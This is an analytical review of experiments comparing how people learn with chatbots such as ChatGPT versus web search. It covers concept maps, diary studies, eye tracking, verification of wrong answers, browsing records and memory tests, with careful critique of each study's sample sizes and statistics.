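In *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?* (2024), renamed *Easy Come, Easy Go?* in a 2025 revision, Yang, Shin and colleagues tested how well 92 university students in South Korea learned unfamiliar material with right and wrong answers. Each student studied on three days, using a different tool for a different topic each day. The tools were a PDF textbook with keyword search switched off, Google, and ChatGPT running on GPT-4o. The topics were the solar system, statistical sampling and databases. Few students knew much about these topics beforehand, and the average score on a three-question pre-test was 0.55.

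A session went as follows:

1. The student received three learning objectives, such as applying Kepler's laws of planetary motion.
2. For 40 minutes, the student wrote down questions, looked for answers with the day's tool and recorded them in notes.
3. The student reviewed the notes for five minutes.
4. The student spent 20 minutes drawing a concept map by hand.
5. The student answered nine multiple-choice questions, some of which required applying or analysing the material.

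A concept map shows ideas as labelled points and the relations between them as labelled lines. On a map about sunscreen, a student might join "spray" to "lungs" with a line labelled "can reach". A list of facts could include both words without showing that the student had connected them, so a map is closer to measuring what people usually mean by depth of understanding.

Students drew maps with an average of 23.8 ideas and 32.8 connections after using ChatGPT, compared with 18.7 ideas and 25.7 connections after using the textbook. Calculated from the published means and standard deviations, d is about 0.6 for ideas and 0.4 for connections. The maps did not differ significantly in their number of levels or in how closely their connections matched those in other students' maps. Students also scored higher on the multiple-choice test after using either Google or ChatGPT than after using the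 textbook.

Yang and colleagues report no significant difference between Google and ChatGPT on the maps or the tests. With 92 students per tool, they could reliably have detected a difference of about d = 0.4 to 0.5, but they may have missed a smaller one. The results for single topics are weaker still, because only about 31 students used each tool on each topic.

Two weeks later, the students answered the same nine questions again in a different order. Averaged over the three topics, they still scored significantly higher on the material they had studied with ChatGPT than on the material from the textbook. The gap had narrowed, but this can happen because people who learned more at the start have more to forget. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that books are better for retention therefore goes beyond their results. The textbook was also at a disadvantage because students had to search it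 by hand within 40 minutes.

The test may have favoured the ChatGPT group. GPT-4o generated both the questions and the answers that group had studied, and it may have used similar terms in both. The researchers and outside professors reviewed the questions for quality, but this would not remove a similarity in wording or emphasis. Marking the students' own explanations would have better tested whether they could put the ideas into words.

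Even so, the students learned about as much from ChatGPT as from Google, as far as a study of this size could detect. The subject was unfamiliar, the test was difficult, and the students had a reason to do well because the top tenth received a 20% bonus. The result seriously challenges the view that AI answers always leave people with shallow knowledge.

### Why the results differ

The three teams differed in almost every choice that a researcher has to make.

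| | Melumad and Yun | Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Practical advice, such as gardening and health | Four public debates | Three university science topics |
| Participants | 10,462 in seven experiments | 194 | 92 |
| Time | Usually free, and chatbot users took less | Free, and chatbot users took more | 40 minutes for everyone |
| AI tool | ChatGPT, AI Overviews or a prepared summary | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o |
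| Guidance on what to learn | The topic and the friend's request | A list of arguments written beforehand | Learning objectives and required notes |
| Main measure | Freely written advice | Arguments and a short explanation | Concept map and multiple-choice test |
| Chatbot compared with search | Shallower | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The results may not conflict, because all the studies could be measuring the same small effect. If the true loss from using a chatbot is small, say d = 0.2, an experiment with 1,104 people would detect it about nine times in ten, while the study of public debates, with 194, would usually miss it. Until someone compares the effect sizes in the advice experiments with those in the smaller studies, this explanation is at least as plausible as any based on the tools or topics.

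Melumad and Yun directly tested four other explanations for their results. The difference persisted when both groups had the same facts, when both used Google, when the chatbot provided links, and when the topic mattered to participants. The remaining explanations come from comparing separate experiments, which differ in many ways at once.

Topic familiarity alone does not explain the disagreement. School uniforms are a familiar topic, but so is healthy living, where Melumad and Yun did find a difference. The Korean students had unfamiliar topics and showed no significant difference between ChatGPT and Google. Debates may still suit chatbots because an answer that sets out both sides gives participants the arguments they have to list. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues found no sign that the tool mattered more for one of their debates than for another, but with about 24 people per combination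 of tool and topic, they could have missed all but a very large difference.

The time people spent fits the pattern better. Chatbot users wrote less substantial advice than searchers when they spent less time, but matched them when they spent as much time or more. If this is the reason, chatbots do harm by letting people stop early. But the students in the sunscreen experiment by Stadler, Bannert and Sailer all had 20 minutes, and those who used ChatGPT still mentioned fewer relevant points in their justifications. Digital Today reports that the eight-day nutrition experiment by Mittal and colleagues also points to less learning with a chatbot. No study has yet randomly assigned both the tool and the time allowed for a single topic.

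The choice of model could also affect how much people learn. The students in the sunscreen study used GPT-3.5, and readers have less to learn from a weak answer. Wright and colleagues found that newer models tend to include a wider range of claims, which should help their users. But a better model would not necessarily remove the loss found in the experiment with identical facts, because the searchers had no better information than the people who read the summary.

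The explanation that best fits all of these experiments is how much guidance people had about what to learn. Yang and colleagues gave students objectives and made them write questions and answers. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues had people write out the arguments they already knew, and then asked for arguments again. In the experiments on gardening and sunscreen, people had only a general request for advice. A searcher with a general request still comes across disagreements and unexpected details while choosing what to read, whereas a chatbot user has a complete-looking answer and may not notice what is missing. With a list of questions, both have a reason to keep looking for information.

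This explanation fits results that were already known, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. Researchers could give half of the chatbot users and half of the search engine users a few questions about vegetable gardens before they start, such as why the planting date matters and what to change in a shady garden, and then ask everyone about a garden they had not read about. If chatbot users did worse than search engine users only when they had no questions, a teacher could prevent most of the loss with a worksheet. If they did worse even with the questions, that would be much stronger evidence that people learn something from working through separate sources that they do not get from a summary.

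## Engagement: how people explore, check and decide to stop

Engagement means reading, comparing, questioning and checking the material. Researchers distinguish behavioural engagement, which a browser log can record, from cognitive engagement, which is the learner's thinking. Someone who opens eight pages about food labels with the television on may think much less than someone who reads one chatbot answer and then, without clicking on anything, works out how much of the sugar in a yogurt was added.

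Two premises of the argument against chatbots concern engagement. Premise 1 is that the chatbot selects, compares and combines information for learners, which matters only if people using a search engine do this themselves. Premise 4 is that learners do not put the effort they save into working on the material in some other way.

### Eight days of learning about nutrition

In the nutrition experiment, Mittal and colleagues studied how people used each tool at home. They randomly assigned 40 people to ChatGPT and 40 to Google without AI summaries. Each morning for eight days, participants received a subtopic, such as how much protein to eat, how to read a food label or how to eat well while travelling. They used their tool for at least ten minutes in any way they liked, then spent at least 20 minutes writing a diary entry about what they had done. The researchers sorted the entries from days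 two to eight using Ellis's stages of information seeking.

| What the diary entry described | ChatGPT (98 entries) | Google (140 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with a narrow question | 33% | 4% |
| Following up a point on one's own initiative | 37% | 28% |
| Browsing without a specific question | 9% | 44% |
| Choosing information by personal relevance | 44% | 49% |
| Choosing information by credibility | 0% | 31% |
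| Going back regularly to a particular source | 0% | 19% |
| Checking a claim against another source | 3% | 19% |
| Taking away general principles | 66% | 97% |
| Taking away a finished product, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |
| Ending satisfied | 88% | 89% |

The two groups differed from the first question. One ChatGPT user gave their height, weight and activity level and asked how much protein, fat and carbohydrate to eat. A Google user searched for the amounts that experts recommend in a balanced meal and found a dietitian's blog that listed them as percentages of total calories. The ChatGPT user's question is more useful for planning dinner, but the blog's percentages apply to anyone.

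ChatGPT also steered people towards finished documents. Another participant asked how much of each nutrient a balanced meal should contain, and ChatGPT gave a sample meal plan, then offered a grocery list. The participant planned to keep using ChatGPT for meal plans after the study. Mittal and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned ChatGPT for office work, where people usually want a document rather than an explanation.

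These figures only partly support premise 1. Google users did far more browsing and choosing than ChatGPT users, but they mentioned credibility in fewer than a third of their entries and a second source in fewer than a fifth. On most days, then, a chatbot would have had no checking to replace. ChatGPT users were not simply passive, since they followed up points on their own initiative at least as often as Google users.

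The percentages are rough because the 98 ChatGPT entries came from only 14 people, and two of the three checks against another source came from the same person. Mittal and colleagues warn against treating the counts as measurements, because people do not write down everything they do. The diaries may also exaggerate the contrast, since a Google user describing a session naturally names the websites and why they seemed trustworthy, while a ChatGPT user may have seen no websites to name.

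### What the nutrition test showed

After the eighth day, participants took a 17-point test with nine multiple-choice and four open questions. ChatGPT users averaged 11.62 and Google users 12.86, a difference of about d = 0.55. Mittal and colleagues report p = 0.069 and describe the result as a trend towards worse learning with ChatGPT.

That p-value appears to be one-sided, meaning it counts only chance differences in one direction. The test statistic (t = −1.523) gives about 0.07 in a one-sided test but about 0.14 in the usual two-sided test, and the researchers had not predicted which group would do better. The margin of error runs from about 0.4 points in favour of ChatGPT to about 2.9 in favour of Google.

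A more serious problem is that only 14 ChatGPT users and 21 Google users completed the study. Some people quit because the diaries and screenshots were too much work, and the researchers removed others whose entries stayed poor after repeated feedback. Random assignment can't keep the groups alike if more than half of the participants leave. Of those who finished, 76% of the Google group had a university or college education, compared with 57% of the ChatGPT group, which could explain part of the gap in scores. The losses could also have hidden a larger gap, if the least patient ChatGPT users quit and the keenest stayed to take the test. The people who finished had scored about the same on a short test at the start (1.64 out of 3 in the ChatGPT group and 1.48 in the Google group), which is somewhat reassuring.

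The researchers then compared the groups on each of the nine multiple-choice questions and found significant differences on two. One question showed the label of a flavoured yogurt and asked what it implied about added sugar. Before the study, 64% of the ChatGPT group and 62% of the Google group answered it correctly. Afterwards, 57% of the ChatGPT group and 95% of the Google group did (p = 0.01). The other question asked for a true statement about animal and plant protein. It was answered correctly by 21% of ChatGPT users and 57% of Google users (p = 0.04).

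Mittal and colleagues rightly call this analysis exploratory. Nine tests at the 5% level have up to a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.006 (0.05 / 9), and neither result meets that threshold. Three people make up 21% of a group of 14, so a few lucky guesses would change the results.

Poorer learning material, rather than effort, is a plausible explanation for both results. In their diaries, several ChatGPT users complained that they never saw a real food label, and one studied the packets in their pantry to make up for this. Others noticed that ChatGPT suggested meat as a source of protein unless they asked for something else. If this is why ChatGPT users did worse, a chatbot that displayed real labels might remove the difference.

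### The work of steering a chatbot

Mittal and colleagues also conclude that ChatGPT users had a higher metacognitive load. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and the load here came from noticing that an answer did not fit the goal, working out why, and rewording the question. One participant asked how to lose weight and kept getting advice on gaining muscle as well. Another received amounts in grams, did not know how to measure food that way, and gave up on the answer. Someone who wanted to learn about the science had to keep turning down diet suggestions.

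This qualifies premise 2, that people make less mental effort with a chatbot. A search engine user who dislikes a page can go back and click on another, whereas a chatbot user has to explain what is wrong with the answer. In cognitive load theory, much of this work is extraneous, because repeatedly rewording a request doesn't teach the user about nutrition. A chatbot could therefore remove one kind of wasted effort but add the effort of rewording requests.

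But the evidence for a higher load is thin. The researchers inferred it from remarks in the diaries and did not ask either group to rate it. Similar shares of entries ended in dissatisfaction, 12% for ChatGPT and 11% for Google. In the sunscreen experiment and the later one with twelve questions, people did rate their effort, and they found the chatbot easier. These results suggest that premise 2 holds for the average session, but that some chatbot sessions become hard work for reasons that don't help the learner.

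### Where people look

Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, recorded eye movements, which, unlike diaries, don't depend on what people remember and choose to write. They randomly assigned 96 students at a Chinese vocational college to ChatGPT, to the Bing search engine without AI answers, or to both tools in separate browser tabs. The students had up to 20 minutes for a workplace problem about an online shop's after-sales rules, with conflicting or incomplete information, and then up to ten minutes for a similar problem with a different case. The researchers told all three groups to check important claims.

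| Measure | Chatbot only | Web search only | Both tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the two problems (minutes) | 24.2 | 29.1 | 26.8 |
| Share of viewing time spent on source information | 11.8% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Clicks on sources | 0.9 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Students who tried to check a claim against a second source | 25% | 69% | 78% |
| Students who copied AI text directly | 44% | 0% | 13% |
| Students who revised their answer | 31% | 59% | 78% |
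| Trust in the tool (1 to 5) | 4.18 | 3.42 | 3.74 |
| Cognitive load (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 3.91 | 3.48 |
| Score on the second problem | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

Students with both tools scored significantly higher on the second problem than students with only the chatbot or only web search, whose scores did not differ significantly from each other. Having a chatbot therefore did not stop students from checking, as long as they also had a search engine and instructions to use it critically.

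Ma and colleagues' results show that behavioural and cognitive engagement can differ. They used regression, which estimates how one factor relates to the score when the others stay the same. Students who spent more of their viewing time on source information scored higher (p = 0.006), as did those who tried to compare sources (p = 0.002). By these estimates, a student who attempted a comparison scored about five or six points more than a similar student who did not. The number of clicks on sources made no significant difference once the researchers took these other factors into account (p = 0.14). A student can open a shop's returns policy without reading it, or find the relevant sentence after opening a single page. Similarly, among the people whose activity Yu, Gadiraju and colleagues logged in 2018, those who opened more pages did not learn more.

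Ma and colleagues acknowledge that students can look at a source without understanding it. The scores are also an imperfect measure of learning. Students could still use their tools on the second problem, so it measured how well they performed with help. The markers also gave points for the quality of the sources, which favoured students who had compared sources, even if they understood the rules no better than the others.

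The low rate of checking in the chatbot group partly reflects the rules of the experiment. These students could not open outside websites, so they could check a claim only by asking ChatGPT for a second source. The experiment shows how people behave with only a chatbot, but most people at home can easily use a search engine too.

The times are more useful because they bear directly on premise 4. Students had 30 minutes in total for the two problems. Web search users took nearly all of it, while chatbot users left almost six minutes unused. They could have used that time to question the answer or rewrite their own, but fewer than a third revised anything. In this experiment, at least, most students did not use the time they saved to work further on the problem. The study of public debates by Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues is an exception, since its chatbot users chose to spend longer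 than the searchers.

### What people do when the chatbot is wrong

Errors make it easier to see whether people check answers. Someone who accepts a correct answer may have thought it through or just copied it, but someone who accepts an obviously wrong answer probably did not check it.

Early studies found that people accepted much of what ChatGPT told them. For *Unreflected Acceptance*, a 2023 physics study, Lars Krupp and colleagues gave 27 students ChatGPT and 12 a search engine. The ChatGPT group wrongly believed that nearly half of their solutions were correct. Students pasted the exercise straight in for 42% of ChatGPT queries and 4% of search engine queries. The Decoder's *Study compares ChatGPT's and Google's search performance and user experience* describes another small experiment from that year, in which ChatGPT users did worse than Google users at fact-checking a news story.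 The researchers judged that 70.8% of the ChatGPT group relied on it too much.

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose delivery vehicles by deciding which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. One group used a search engine, and the other used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered single questions. Each person compared five pairs. The researchers chose the last pair because the model tended to get it wrong, giving one car's cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down.

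People averaged 3.4 minutes per choice with the search engine and 1.6 minutes with the LLM. On the first four pairs, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time. On the last pair, 93% of search engine users still chose correctly, but only 47% of LLM users did.

On the last pair, 30 of the 51 LLM users asked a single question. Twenty-three of them received a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong car. Most of those who went wrong had pasted in the whole problem. The 11 people who asked at least four questions all received correct information and chose the right car. Nobody who received a wrong answer went back to check it. At the end, both groups gave their tool similarly high ratings for reliability.

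In a second experiment, with 120 people and an older model, Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted figures in red when the model had assigned them a low probability. On the difficult pair, accuracy was 26% with plain text, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the tool also marked more reliable figures in green. The colours helped mainly because they led people to ask further questions. Without them, many people stopped too soon because they saw no reason on the screen to continue.

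Both experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. When Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) planned a similar study, *The Decision to Verify*, they found that newer chatbots correctly answered most of the questions earlier ones had got wrong. They had to write harder questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. They then showed 199 participants six chatbot answers, three right and three wrong, with a web search button beside each.

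Many participants accepted wrong answers even though search was one click away. Whether they checked depended more on the person than on the answer. Some checked everything, including correct answers, and others never saw a need to check. The chatbot's answers included links to its sources, but only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened came from these links. Link use seemed higher in the experiment by Melumad and Yun, where about one person in four clicked on a link.

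Yazan and colleagues also found that people who consulted a second AI tool were more often right, while those who used ordinary web search were not. This does not show that web search is a poor way to check, because the researchers had used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. Anyone who searched was therefore likely to find pages that repeated the mistake.

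People tend to check a chatbot's answers differently from search results. In *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) watched 30 adults use Google and Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023 to resolve everyday questions about science. With the chatbot, participants often checked whether it had summarised its sources accurately, but not whether other sources agreed. An accurate summary can still mislead if the chatbot has drawn on only one side of a dispute. Many participants also trusted an answer because they recognised the name of a website it cited. In *Who says that's true?*, a short account of the study, the researchers add that almost nobody used the conversation to ask for evidence or to challenge the chatbot's choice of sources, though it was easy to do so.

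Exploring less does not always lead to worse decisions. NIM's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making* describes an experiment in which 1,503 Americans used ChatGPT or Google to choose the best of three smartphones or theme parks. Yazan and colleagues report that the chatbot users visited fewer websites and performed no worse. When the answer is right and the person only needs to choose, stopping early saves time and has no downside, but a person who wanted to learn how to compare phones loses more by stopping early.

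### What browsing records show

Browsing records show what people do on their own, whereas in experiments researchers choose the tool and often the topic. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, recorded the browsing of 308 American volunteers and divided it into sessions, which ended after 30 minutes without activity. Among people who used chatbots, sessions with a chatbot but no search engine included about six websites on average, compared with 17 for sessions with only a search engine and 21 for sessions with both.

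Much of this difference comes from the length of the sessions, so it is weaker evidence that chatbots narrow exploration than it first appears. When Gholami and colleagues compared sessions of similar length by the same person, those with only a chatbot covered about as many sites as those with only a search engine. Sessions with both still covered about two more. Comparing sessions of similar length may correct too much, since a chatbot could narrow exploration by ending sessions sooner. The records also include everything people did online, so a visit to an online shop counts as much as one to a medical journal.

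The most reliable finding is that people rarely use a chatbot on its own. Chatbot users used a chatbot at all in only about 8% of their sessions. When people switched between a search engine and a chatbot and did not switch back, 60% of the switches were to the chatbot and 40% were to the search engine. In these cases, people therefore finished with the chatbot more often than they started with it, although some who moved to a search engine may have been checking an answer.

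Two studies of people who took up chatbots seem to disagree. Gholami and colleagues followed 4,394 people in an American browsing panel and found that they visited more websites in the twelve weeks after they began using a chatbot regularly. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes an analysis by Nicolas Padilla and colleagues of 2,041 people who started using chatbots in 2022 and 2023. These people's use of search engines hardly changed for about five months and then fell by 21.7%. Searches with question words such as "how" and "why" fell sharply, while searches for a particular website held steady.

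The difference in timing may explain much of the disagreement, because the decline in Padilla's data began around week 20, after Gholami and colleagues had stopped measuring. People may use a new chatbot alongside search until they learn which questions it handles well, and then stop searching for those. Neither study randomly assigned people to use a chatbot, so other causes could have affected how much they browsed. For example, someone who starts using a chatbot while planning a move abroad will visit many websites that month anyway.

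AI summaries appear on search pages without anyone asking for them, so people have less chance to form their own habits. UCLA Anderson Review cites a Pew Research Center study of almost 70,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025.

| What people did | AI summary on the page | No AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

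The article also reports an estimate by the research firm SparkToro that up to 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a publicly available website.

These figures fit the experiments, in which people with a ready answer looked at fewer sources. They don't show how much of the change the summaries caused, because Google displays summaries mainly for searches that ask for information, and people may click less on those anyway. Fewer clicks also don't always mean less learning, since someone checking when a pharmacy closes doesn't need to read several pages. But even without a summary, people in the Pew study clicked on an ordinary result in only 15% of searches, so reading and comparing several pages is rare. For premise 1, this means a chatbot often replaces a glance at a results page rather than a careful comparison.

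### Why people stop

People rarely know in advance how much there is to learn about a subject, so they stop when they feel they know enough. Part of that feeling comes from fluency, the ease with which they take in information. Ease is often a sign of knowledge, since people find it easier to read about things they already understand. But good writing can also make an unfamiliar subject easy to read about, and readers can mistake that ease for understanding.

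Reading several web pages interrupts this feeling. When a regulator and a campaign group disagree about sunscreen, the reader notices that something still needs explaining. A chatbot's answer may resolve the disagreement early or omit it, and then ends with a conclusion. Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which people who mainly used chatbots felt more confident even when their accuracy was low, and several explained that the answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense".

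The conversational form adds to the effect. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 1,222 people. They presented the same information as typed chatbot replies, as a voice assistant's speech or as a page in an online encyclopedia. Half of the topics contained factual mistakes or contradictions. People found the information more credible in conversational form. The wording was the same in each format, so fluent wording alone cannot explain the difference.

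Web search also produces false confidence. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil had some people look up answers online to questions such as how a zipper works, while others answered without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated things, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. People who had searched rated themselves higher. The effect remained when the comparison group read the same text without searching, and it appeared even when searches turned up no answer. The researchers concluded that people mistake access to information for knowledge in their own heads.

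Emmaline Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh found the effect again in four experiments in 2023. People who searched for explanations were more confident in their ability to explain than people who read the same explanations without searching. In the last experiment, some people could not search and only saw a list of search results with short excerpts. They were as confident as those who searched, so Eliseev and Marsh attribute the effect to previewing the content, not to searching.

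This changes how to interpret the self-ratings in Melumad and Yun's experiments, where searchers rated their own learning higher than chatbot users did. Searchers may have learned more, but they may also have felt more knowledgeable because they had seen a page of results first. People who read a summary resemble Fisher's comparison group, who received the text without looking for it. Someone who questions a chatbot for half an hour is harder to classify, because they usually see no list of results but may still gain false confidence from the fluent answers.

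## Memory: what remains when the tool is gone

Many experiments on chatbots test what people know without the tool right after the session. A few test people again days or weeks later, which can show whether a difference between chatbot users and search engine users lasts, and why one group remembers less.

### Never learned or soon forgotten

Someone who reads about sunscreen and can't explain a month later why sprays are riskier than creams may have forgotten the reason or never taken it in. Likewise, if chatbot users remember less than searchers, they may have skimmed the answer and absorbed little of it, or absorbed as much and forgotten it sooner. Psychologists call forming a memory "encoding". A learner whose encoding is weak needs to work harder on the material the first time, while one who forgets quickly needs to review it later.

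A single test can't separate the two, but an immediate test and a delayed one can. The scores below are invented.

| Problem | Searchers, at once | Searchers, after a month | Chatbot users, at once | Chatbot users, after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak encoding | 60 | 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Faster forgetting | 60 | 50 | 60 | 35 |

The chatbot users finish with 35 points in both rows. In the first row, they and the searchers each lose 10 points, so the whole gap was there from the start. In the second row, the chatbot users lose 25. Forgetting rates did differ in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment on retrieval practice, where students who only reread the passages forgot far more in a week than those who practised recalling them.

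That experiment also shows a drawback of testing people twice. The first test gives everyone practice in recalling the material, which slows forgetting and may hide a difference between the tools.

### Three programs in C

Bergh and Vassar used both tests in an experiment at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, published in September 2026. They recruited 59 computing students who were taking their first programming course or had recently finished it. They randomly assigned the students, balancing the groups by gender, to use either ChatGPT (running GPT-4.5) or Google with its AI features switched off. They excluded one student who never used ChatGPT and three who did not attempt the last task, leaving 29 in the ChatGPT group and 26 in the search group.

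Students had 30 minutes to complete three short C programs, each missing one function. Software marked the code by running it. The students answered the same ten open questions immediately afterwards and again 48 hours later, both times without access to their code. Three markers, who did not know which tool each student had used, scored the answers, and their scores agreed closely.

| Measure | Web search | ChatGPT |
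|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 69% | 89% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 53% | 41% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 52% | 39% |
| Share of the code that students felt was their own | 81% | 45% |
| Time spent on the three programs | 24.1 minutes | 16.4 minutes |

The differences in code, recall and ownership are statistically significant, but the researchers did not test the difference in time. The recall gaps are moderate to large, at about 0.7 and 0.8 standard deviations.

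Over the two days, ChatGPT users lost 2 points and searchers lost 1, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.39). The gap therefore already existed at the end of the session, which suggests weak encoding. The experiment provides much less evidence about forgetting, because on average the students forgot almost nothing. They had practised recalling the answers only two days earlier, and a difference in forgetting might appear after a month.

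The students also rated their mental effort after each program on the nine-point Paas scale. Both groups averaged 2.9 for the first program. By the third, the searchers averaged about 5.2 and the ChatGPT users about 4.0. This difference in the rise was only just significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.047). Difficulty ratings also rose, with no significant difference between the groups. The ChatGPT users apparently noticed that the tasks were getting harder but increased their effort less.

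Pupil size and heart-rate variability did not differ significantly between the groups. The heart data are inconclusive because the sensor gave good readings for only about a third of the tasks. Students wore it on the upper arm, and it may have fitted badly or moved as they typed. The eye tracker gave good readings for about 80% of tasks, but the pupil data are hard to interpret because the researchers compared each task with five minutes of copying out code. About half of the students rated the copying as at least as much effort as the first program.

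The cause of the recall gap is uncertain because the searchers also spent more time on the code. Both groups spent about four minutes on the first program, but on the third the searchers spent 11.4 minutes and the ChatGPT users 5.9. Three ChatGPT users finished it in under a minute. The searchers may have remembered more because they thought harder, or because they looked at the code for 50% longer overall. Bergh and Vassar acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate these explanations.

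### What the quiz asked

The ten questions covered general programming ideas and details of the code each student had submitted. The first asked students to recall a line of their own code.

| Recall of a line | Web search, at once | Web search, after 48 hours | ChatGPT, at once | ChatGPT, after 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 22 | 17 | 14 | 13 |
| Partial | 3 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 7 | 12 |

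One ChatGPT user answered "Absolutely not". The marking scheme gave two points for accurate recall and one for partial recall. Scored this way, the searchers' average fell from 90% to 81% and the ChatGPT users' from 62% to 52%. Students did forget something on this question, and the two groups again lost about the same amount.

However, recalling a line is a poor test of programming knowledge. Of the 29 ChatGPT users, 15 pasted in the instructions or the starter code and accepted the solution. The other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. A student who has never typed a line will struggle to recall it, much as ChatGPT users in the EEG study struggled to quote their own essays. The generation effect would produce a gap in recall even if both groups had learned the same amount about C.

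The question about a line of code accounts for only about a quarter of the overall gap. Searchers led by about 2.4 points out of 20 on the immediate test, and this question contributed nearly 0.6 of those points, according to the published counts. Some of the other questions also asked about details of the submitted code, and Bergh and Vassar did not compare the groups question by question. The quiz therefore shows that ChatGPT users remembered less about the work they had handed in, but it is weaker evidence that they knew less about programming.

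Remembering their own code helps programmers who have to fix it the following week. For a student preparing for an exam, writing a new function in C without any tool would be a better test.

### Three weeks later

*Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (Akgun and Toker, 2025) tested students' knowledge of a subject rather than their memory of their own work, and did so after a longer delay. The study randomly assigned 123 information systems students to ChatGPT, Google, a PDF textbook or no tool. The students attended a lecture on data privacy, worked on a task with their tool in a lab session, and then took a quiz without it. They did this for each of three tasks: explaining the main ideas, advising a company, and evaluating a company's privacy notice. Three weeks after the last task, they answered reworded questions on the same material.

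| Group | Explaining: at once, later | Advising: at once, later | Evaluating: at once, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 82.6, 65.5 | 67.9, 64.5 | 41.2, 39.9 |
| Google | 79.1, 67.8 | 66.6, 63.1 | 41.5, 40.6 |
| Textbook | 66.0, 67.6 | 60.8, 61.3 | 42.7, 41.9 |
| No tool | 60.2, 59.3 | 47.7, 45.9 | 46.0, 44.2 |

The evidence that ChatGPT users forgot faster than Google users is weak. On the first task, ChatGPT users lost 17.1 points and Google users lost 11.3. ChatGPT users were 3.5 points ahead at first (plus or minus about 9) and 2.3 behind three weeks later (plus or minus about 12), with margins of error calculated from the published spread of scores. The four groups did differ significantly in how much they lost, largely because students with a textbook or no tool lost almost nothing. On the other two tasks, the ChatGPT and Google groups lost nearly the same amount.

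Akgun and Toker's results give no clear sign that ChatGPT users remember less than searchers. But with 38 ChatGPT users and 29 Google users, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.7 or larger. Every group had also attended lectures on the same material, which probably made the groups' scores more alike. The textbook group's scores on the first two tasks rose slightly over the three weeks, so the later questions may have been easier, or the students may have reviewed the subject.

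The content of the quizzes may explain the different results in Sydney. Akgun and Toker asked about the subject, and ChatGPT users did about as well as searchers. Bergh and Vassar also asked about code that many of their ChatGPT users had not written, and there the ChatGPT users did worse.

### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers understood a new library (a set of ready-made code) after using it. They did the research at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, with 52 people who regularly programmed in Python. None had used the library, Trio, which lets a program do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run.

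The control group could search the web and read the instructions, which explained the main ideas and gave examples. The other group had the same resources plus a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution. The experiment therefore compares web search with web search plus a chatbot. It may not reveal much about the value of searching, since the instructions covered most of what people needed.

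Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. They had to find faults in code, work out what code did and explain how Trio works, but not write code. Anthropic reports average scores of 50% for people who had used the assistant and 67% for those who had not. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either difference is fairly large (d = 0.74, p = 0.01). People with the assistant had finished the coding task about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

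The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. People in the control group typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with the assistant. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio starts tasks, so people who fixed them had practised what the quiz tested.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people with the assistant by how they had used it.

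| Style of use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
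| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33% on the quiz. The 12 in the other rows averaged 69%, about the same as the control group. This suggests that using a chatbot doesn't have to reduce learning. But people chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may already have been more able or more interested. The highest score comes from just two people.

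These results also help address the doubts about the Sydney experiment. Nine people pasted the AI's code and nine typed it out by hand, and their quiz scores hardly differed. Typing alone therefore seems to add little understanding, although it may well help someone recall a line. The people who repeatedly asked the AI to fix their code spent the longest on the tasks and scored lowest, so time alone does not explain learning either. Some of them probably took longer because they were already struggling.

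Shen and Tamkin tested people only once, immediately after the tasks, so the lower scores reflect weak encoding and do not measure later forgetting. Several people who had the assistant said they wished they had paid more attention to Trio. The researchers had told everyone to work as fast as they could, which probably encouraged people to let the assistant do the work.

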